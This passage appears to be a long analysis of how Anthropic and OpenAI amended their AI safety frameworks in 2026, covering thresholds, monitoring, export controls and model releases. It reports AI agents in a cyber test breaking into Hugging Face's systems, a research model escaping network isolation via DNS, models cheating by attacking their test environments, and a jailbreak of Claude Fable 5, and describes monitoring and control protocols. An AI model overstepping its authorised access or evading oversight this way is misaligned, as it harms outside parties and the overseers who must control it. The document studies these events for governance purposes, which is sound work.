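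Suppose instead that AI doubles the researchers' productivity and changes nothing else. They can improve the algorithms faster, but the company still has only the computing power it has bought. Even if algorithms improved twice as fast as usual, efficiency would rise ninefold instead of threefold, and the total gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9), or one and a half normal years of progress, since 9 to the power of 1.5 is 27. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 27-fold in a year, three times the normal speed.

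The effect of doubled productivity could be even smaller. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. For example, researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to run.

The April amendment therefore ruled out the reading that would have triggered the threshold sooner. Anthropic said on its web page that the change did not significantly alter the substance of the policy. In the change log, it broadly repeated this but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold, intended to match what it had originally meant.

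By July, Anthropic had also changed the baseline. In February, it compared progress with the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Under version 3.4, progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. This may have raised the threshold considerably. Zinner reports that, in its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that a speedup in 2025 had come mainly from factors other than AI. If so, the new baseline could include the faster pace of 2025, which the February baseline left out.

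The July amendment also established that AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools restored it to normal, the threshold would not be met, even though AI had doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and a steady overall pace gives less reason to expect a runaway trend. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold. A separate threshold, for AI systems that could sabotage important work, covers some of the danger in that case.

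One part of the July wording works in the opposite direction, because an expected doubling is enough. A rule based only on observed progress could take effect too late, since many of the best measures appear only after the research that produced them. Anthropic relied on this part of the definition in November.

### Redefining the threshold for novel weapons

Version 3.3, effective 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the threat more closely. It made the threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another.

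The February wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to create and deploy a weapon. The weapon had to be potentially far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the revised wording, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough, but the model must now be able to substitute for the experts whose scarcity is currently the main obstacle to developing such a weapon.

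Anthropic's definition describes a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading programmes. A model meets the definition if the team could use it to complete the whole process from design to deployment, but would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

A model that gave a team valuable help with several stages of an exceptionally destructive weapon, without being able to replace the specialist, might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. A model that could fully replace the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet only the new threshold. Models will probably become useful assistants well before they can replace leading specialists, and if so, they will usually meet the new threshold later than they would have met the old one.

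Because the baseline stays fixed at 2023 as AI improves, a developer cannot argue that its latest model adds little to what criminals or states could already do with last year's model.

### How close the amendments came to releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, 14 days after version 3.3 took effect. It released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 16 days after version 3.4. Both times, it had redefined a threshold when the new models were presumably almost finished.

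The timing does not establish a motive. As in May 2025, Anthropic may have noticed problems with the wording only when it had to apply it. The company also released models often enough in 2026 that an amendment made for unrelated reasons could easily have come shortly before a release.

The company also had less to gain from moving a threshold than it would have had in 2025, because crossing either one no longer led automatically to a pause. Avoiding the automated-research threshold still had some value, since crossing it could bring the competitor-related duties into force and would make outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted Risk Report. But Anthropic invited METR to review its evidence before declaring the threshold met, and then declared it met under the July wording within four months. A company trying to avoid the threshold would probably have acted differently.

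A better test would be to apply the old wording to the new models. If Mythos 5 met the February definition for novel weapons but not the May one, the timing would look much more significant. If it met both or neither, the amendment made no difference to that release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has sections on the changes to both thresholds, so the policy was not the only place to find them, but the report came out in August, after all three models were available.

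### More oversight, less internal sharing

Some of the amendments gave people outside management more power. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust when choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report. Version 3.2, effective 29 April, required the Trust's approval. It also entitled the Trust to regular briefings and allowed it to request an outside review of all or part of a report. The Trust can therefore request a review even when no model has crossed a threshold, although that review may be private.

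Outside reviewers assess whether Anthropic has provided enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether its redactions are reasonable. They must not disclose confidential details, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of its conduct. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in the company.

Anthropic also reduced the required readership of unredacted reports to 200 employees in version 3.4. It explained that some information was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate more widely in a growing company. All regular-clearance staff still receive a version with minimal redactions.

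This is a reasonable security measure, but it weakens accountability. The policy depends on employees to notice if the public version of a report leaves out something important and to raise concerns. Two hundred people may well be enough, but that depends on who they are, and management can choose them. The same version of the policy also allows Anthropic to give different sections of a report to different outside reviewers, so it can satisfy the requirement without any one reviewer reading the full report.

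Anthropic also loosened the internal review. In version 3.0, it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each draft. In version 3.4, it promises to seek comprehensive internal feedback but does not require the reviewers to be separate from the authors.

### What Anthropic activated in November 2026

The Financial Times reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut that the company had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article, repeated the claim without identifying the part. The securities filing of 10 November, quoted by Zinner, suggests that this part was the threshold for automated research. Anthropic declared that threshold met and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

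Five days earlier, METR had published its review of the August risk report and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

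The estimate's range is wide enough to include both a clear crossing of the threshold and a clear miss. Outsiders cannot narrow it much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

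The November determination is even harder to assess than METR's estimate, since it depends on forecasts. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

Under version 3.4, a company at this threshold should have several measures in hand, and Anthropic had made progress on some of them before November:

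- Ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had launched these projects by April.
- Automated testing that finds more jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic recorded this goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target date.
- Records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or by the AI systems themselves.
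- Systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour and tendencies, including work on the model's internal mechanisms.
- Risk Reports on the progress of this work, with review by at least one independent outside party.

Crossing the threshold therefore gave Anthropic reasons to finish work it had mostly already planned, but did not require the company to stop training.

It is less clear whether this brought the duties to delay closer. Those duties apply to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as models it concludes have crossed the threshold. The November determination did not rest on any current model, so perhaps no existing model qualifies. But one of the duties also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and a determination based on future models may well meet that condition. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

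### The delay from November to January

On 30 November, three weeks after the determination, Amodei announced a delay of six weeks or more in pre-training. He did not attribute the delay to the determination. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he said that no safety or security incident had prompted it and that Anthropic had acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

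This fits Anthropic's general freedom to pause, which it had spelled out in version 3.1, better than it fits either duty to delay. The determination and METR's findings may each have influenced the decision, but neither the policy nor Amodei's quoted remarks show that Anthropic was obliged to wait.

The delay had practical results. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, the company had already reassigned dozens of employees to safety-related work and planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

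Anthropic slowed down on its own, without evidence that all its competitors would do the same, and evidently believed it could withstand the delay. This suggests that a company can make some firm commitments to wait without giving up its place at the frontier. It does not refute the collective-action argument, because a planned six-week delay is much easier to bear than a halt of unknown length.

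Amodei continued to reject a general pause. He wrote that stopping was infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the technology's benefits were great. He also thought that developers could build AI safely, and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained why he was confident that AI could be built safely, or how the company would recognise that it was wrong. The promise to stop is a weak if-then commitment because its trigger is a change in Anthropic's own opinion.

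Instead of a pause, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace of development. Such laws would address the collective action problem directly because they would also bind Anthropic's American competitors.

Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. The shorter wait prevents Anthropic from using a new model to work on its successor immediately, but allows much less time to discover a problem.

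The waiting period addresses the danger behind the automated-research threshold more directly than most measures in the policy. Yet version 3.4, still the latest on Anthropic's policy page on 13 November, does not include it. Amodei described the company's voluntary actions as first steps that it hoped "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic writes the waiting period into the policy, the company can shorten or abandon it without a board vote, consultation with the Trust or a change-log entry.

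## OpenAI, 2026: rewriting the safety framework as Astra neared its highest risk level

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 after concluding that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework then in force, dated April 2025, did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed. Anthropic had changed the text of its policy before its models reached the higher thresholds, whereas OpenAI tightened its internal practice over a few weeks, announced that it would update the framework, and released the model before doing so.

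### From four risk levels to two

OpenAI adopted the first version of the framework, labelled a beta, on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). It covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy. In each category OpenAI would score a model as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

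The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, keeps only the top two levels and no longer gives the model a separate score with its safeguards in place. Instead, OpenAI judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
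|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Main categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Requirements at High | Harden security, and do not deploy until safeguards bring the score down to medium | Apply security controls during development, and do not deploy until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
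| Requirements at Critical | Do not develop the model's capabilities further until safeguards bring the score down to high | Sufficiently minimise the risk during development as well, and halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Careless release by a rival | No special rule | OpenAI may adjust its requirements on certain conditions |

OpenAI said in the change log that the low and medium levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, in which medium was the highest score a released model could have. A better reason for the change was that the old test reran the same evaluations with the safeguards in place, so a model that refused most dangerous requests might pass even if a determined user could get round the refusals. Version 2 requires OpenAI to identify the ways a model could cause severe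 harm, match each to a safeguard and assess the remaining risk.

The new test is more thorough but has no fixed pass mark. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, and senior management decides. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but under version 2 it seeks outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

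OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In 2023, it had described a critical model as one that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and had called such a model a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. By 2025, it had concluded that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now deals with persuasion through its behaviour rules for models, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may limit the harm, but the framework no longer bars the release of a highly persuasive model.

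OpenAI also changed some thresholds, and one of these changes later affected Astra. In 2023, one way for a model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity was to find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws still unknown to a program's makers) "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires the model to do this only "in many hardened real-world critical systems". No practical test could cover all software, so the change made the threshold much easier to reach and to recognise. The other way to reach Critical, devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal, stayed the same.

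The threshold for biological and chemical weapons moved in the opposite direction. In 2023, a model that could help anyone at all create a known weapon counted as Critical. Version 2 does not list this ability at the Critical level.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 also introduced a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must "publicly acknowledge" the adjustment. The adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk" of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

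The argument for the clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds to what already exists. If criminals can get dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but still restrict legitimate users. However, the least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone else. OpenAI could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than that developer's, and other companies with a similar clause could follow. The requirement to remain more protective would stop them from undercutting one another indefinitely, but it does not require a large margin.

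A rival's weak safeguards could also influence a release decision without OpenAI formally invoking the clause and making the public acknowledgement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rival models and their safeguards.

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay also depend on competitors, but they apply only under certain competitive conditions, while OpenAI's requirement applies by default and allows an exception. OpenAI did not cite the exception in its August and September 2026 posts about Astra, and it was raising its requirements during that period.

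### The Hugging Face breach

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Less than two months later, an incident exposed a weakness in the Preparedness Framework.

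In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on an unreleased model other than Astra. Under version 2, OpenAI uses evaluations to find out how dangerous a model is and must have most safeguards ready before release, but in this case the harm happened during the evaluation itself.

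OpenAI had partly foreseen the danger, warning in version 2 that a model able to bypass its sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) or its monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. It also required safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. Whether this requirement covered the July test is debatable, because a research test is not clearly a deployment.

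OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later tested the scenario again and concluded that the safeguards it already used on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company only needed to extend those safeguards to research, which version 2 did not clearly require.

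### August: slower training and a promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments. It paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by OpenAI's safety framework.

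On 18 August the company described a wider set of changes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had slowed its work in several overlapping ways:

- Immediately after the breach, it stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could resume.
- For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards, on its latest models intended for release.
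- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The run restarted on 28 August.
- It kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they could meet the new security requirements.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach that went beyond the current one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI regarded the original framework as obsolete for systems that could hack autonomously. In its post, however, OpenAI proposed to build on the framework and gave no date for a new version.

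### Mandatory monitoring before a written rule

Monitoring was the most expensive of the new safeguards with published costs. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it contacts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

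OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power a model uses to produce the outputs being monitored, and said the figure varied substantially between workloads. The estimate does not cover computing that OpenAI does not monitor, although The Next Web described it as "a fifth of the machine".

OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. From 7 August, it also required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools.

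None of this required an amendment, because Version 2 already mentioned monitoring as one possible argument that a model was safe, along with others, such as the model being unable to act autonomously or reliably following instructions. In August, OpenAI made monitoring an internal condition for continuing certain work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed with their workloads until they met the requirements.

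The company could therefore act within days of the July breach instead of waiting for a new document. Researchers know the rule applies when it stops their training runs. The public has much less to rely on, because OpenAI could narrow or drop the monitoring without amending the framework and has not promised to announce such a change. The 20 per cent is only an estimate of what monitoring requires, so OpenAI could use less without breaking any commitment, and might do so simply because its detectors had become more efficient.

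### The missing standard for Critical models

The framework did not specify safeguards for the Critical level before Astra reached it. Version 2 refers to a High standard for safeguards and security, but for Critical capability it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified a standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Missing this expectation did not break a commitment, because OpenAI had not promised the update. But the company evidently knew in April 2025 that it still had to write an important part of the framework.

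OpenAI also had some warning that time was short, because in February 2026, six months before it announced that Astra might be Critical, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under version 2, OpenAI has to start working on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before it formally determines that the model has done so. It may well have been doing this work privately. In July, however, OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team that had owned the framework and described this as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing, The Next Web reports.

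It is less clear whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. It continued some Astra training and evaluation under stricter controls throughout August. On 28 August it restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, and it did not designate Astra as Critical until four days later.

The wording gives OpenAI a reasonable defence. In early August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but it had not determined that it was. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical, version 2 requires additional safeguards during development but does not mention a halt. The instruction to halt also ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it does not require them to appear in the framework itself. OpenAI could argue that its August security requirements met this condition.

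The weakness of this defence is that OpenAI published only a general description of those requirements. For example, it said it would isolate risky workloads so that a single compromise would not give a model unauthorised internet access, but it did not publish a test of whether the isolation was good enough for a Critical model. Outsiders can see that OpenAI had raised its standards, but not whether it had specified a Critical standard before work continued.

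### Astra's designation and release

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a software engine that runs code in web browsers. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered and used two unreported flaws. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

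OpenAI judged in the same post that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users and from the model taking unauthorised actions on its own. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach by giving the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to cheat this way 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

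These improvements are large, but they don't show by themselves that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the jailbreak requests, although OpenAI's separate filters and monitoring for suspicious accounts might stop many of those. Version 2 doesn't specify how often an attack may succeed before the remaining risk is too high. A model that behaves well in a simulation can also behave badly in situations the simulation didn't cover.

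OpenAI dealt with part of the remaining risk by restricting access. It reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. Ordinary users would get the model with monitoring that could interrupt legitimate tasks. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review an action before the task continued, while a task running through OpenAI's API would stop.

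On the day of the designation, OpenAI declined to say when Astra would become broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It began the rollout two days later, on 3 September, AFP reported. OpenAI had also kept the details of its safety tests for a system card it would publish at launch, so outside experts could not examine the full evidence before the release.

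OpenAI released Astra under version 2 of the framework. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's post, does not give the version number, but its words "Preparedness Framework" link to the April 2025 update. The definition of Critical also includes a phrase that OpenAI introduced in version 2, "many hardened real-world critical systems". Although The Next Web and Axios both reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, the threshold that Astra crossed came partly from the 2025 revision.

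### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unfinished rewrite

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI had announced in August that it was strengthening network isolation to prevent this kind of access. After the incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. The failure shows that OpenAI could overestimate controls it had only recently strengthened, but not that Astra's public safeguards were inadequate, because it occurred in a research environment.

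On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for doing so reliably. Version 2 of the safety framework already gave OpenAI enough authority to withhold the new model.

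The same day, OpenAI published early guidelines for what it would require before continuing a frontier training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

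On 18 November, OpenAI extended the approach to the whole life of a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* covers research, internal use and public release in turn, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and discusses the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. Once employees can use it with the company's code and internal messages, containment is looser, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on close monitoring. IT之家 reports that the company had also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. This makes stopping a workload faster, but a person or system must still notice the problem first.

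OpenAI had apparently not published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by December 2026. In its September guidelines, it said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", without saying whether this would be the new version or a separate document. The November post explained OpenAI's practices but did not replace version 2. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that OpenAI's most important new rules were still spread across blog posts and internal requirements more than three months after it promised to update the framework.

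### Learning from an incident and judging a finished model

There is a good case for changing the rules after an incident like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI wrote version 2 when none of its models could do what Astra did, so it had to guess which activities would be dangerous. The breach showed that an evaluation could harm an outside company and that OpenAI might underestimate its own model. Waiting to finish a new framework would have exposed other people to a risk OpenAI already understood. Most of the August changes also tightened OpenAI's obligations in practice, which took considerable computing power and delayed research.

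This argument is strongest for the safeguards on research, where the breach provided new evidence. It explains the missing Critical standard less well, since OpenAI had known about that gap for 16 months. The argument is also weaker if OpenAI had many earlier chances to learn. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. No court has tested that claim yet.

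Critics can object that OpenAI was writing the standard for judging a finished model. It concluded that the safeguards were sufficient 25 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. By then it knew what Astra could do, which safeguards it could build quickly and what it would lose by delaying longer. Even people acting in good faith may find it easier to call the available safeguards adequate than to set a requirement that keeps a nearly finished product off the market. If OpenAI had published a Critical standard in 2025, outsiders could at least have compared Astra with it.

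The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against this suspicion, since a developer that always adjusted its standards to fit its products would have released the model. OpenAI had planned to release it within weeks but held it back, apparently because it failed on a quality the company had already identified as important. However, outsiders can learn little from the decision about where the pass mark was or whether the first Astra cleared it comfortably.

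Independent assessors could help to answer that question. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. The assessors will examine, among other things, misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and the quality of its alignment tests. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They could find that a safeguard is weak without establishing whether OpenAI had broken a rule by relying on it.

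OpenAI has since argued for setting standards earlier. On 30 November, it proposed industry-wide limits requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations. It cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common rules. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to show that its monitoring was adequate before building Astra, when changing its plans would have been much easier.

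## Claude Fable 5: new conditions imposed three days after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. In the earlier cases, developers rewrote their own rules, whereas here a government imposed the new condition on a model that people were already using.

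| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of trusted cybersecurity partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | The general public again | A set of US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this testing took thousands of hours in total and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company had also warned at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

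Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards within days and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had brought it up during a call with the White House on another subject. A person quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

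Accounts differ on how much chance Anthropic had to respond. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat. Amodei then argued over several calls that the bypass was narrow. Officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and did not accept his argument. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

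Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this had damaged officials' trust and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's discovery prompted the directive but was not the only reason for it.

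### What an export-control directive is

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending a sensitive product or technology abroad. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Lutnick's letter therefore covered many of Anthropic's employees, though not foreign citizens with permanent US residence.

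The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule. It can act faster by telling a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

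The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code.

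Lawyers disagreed about whether the directive was valid. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on enough of those answers, but its regulations do not count potential access as a release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible, partly because an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might itself be controlled technology. He doubted that this could justify a ban on all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

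### The dispute over the bypass

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but thought it gave attackers almost nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask.

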